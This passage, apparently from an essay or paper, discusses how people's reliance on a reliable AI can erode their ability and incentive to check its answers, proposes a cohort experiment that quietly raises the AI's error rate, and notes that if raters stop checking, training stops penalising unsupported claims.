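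Lost competence leads people to check less by raising c, whereas with learning they check less because e has fallen. Someone who has never practised checking may need 40 minutes to do what once took two. For that person, even the check on the drug dose takes longer than the 20 minutes it would save. Skipping it is reasonable given their abilities, so neither their choices between answers nor their explanations would reveal a problem.

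To find out whether people who trust a reliable AI can still catch its errors, researchers could give people born in different decades the same set of AI answers, raise the error rate partway through without telling them, and measure who starts checking again and how long each check takes. A cohort that notices the errors and checks as quickly as older cohorts has not lost its ability to check by trusting a reliable system. If it notices the errors but checks slowly, it needs practice. If it does not notice them, it cannot tell whether its trust is still justified, and its choices are poor evidence of how reliable an answer is.

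A cohort can also lose a safeguard that none of its members would miss. Each person can safely skip checks as long as enough others report errors, because those reports help to keep the model accurate. If nearly everyone stops checking, including the raters, training no longer penalises unsupported claims, and e can rise without anyone noticing. In the case of the sources, a developer could give younger users the short answers they prefer, keep the sources one tap away, and pay trained people to keep checking a sample of answers.
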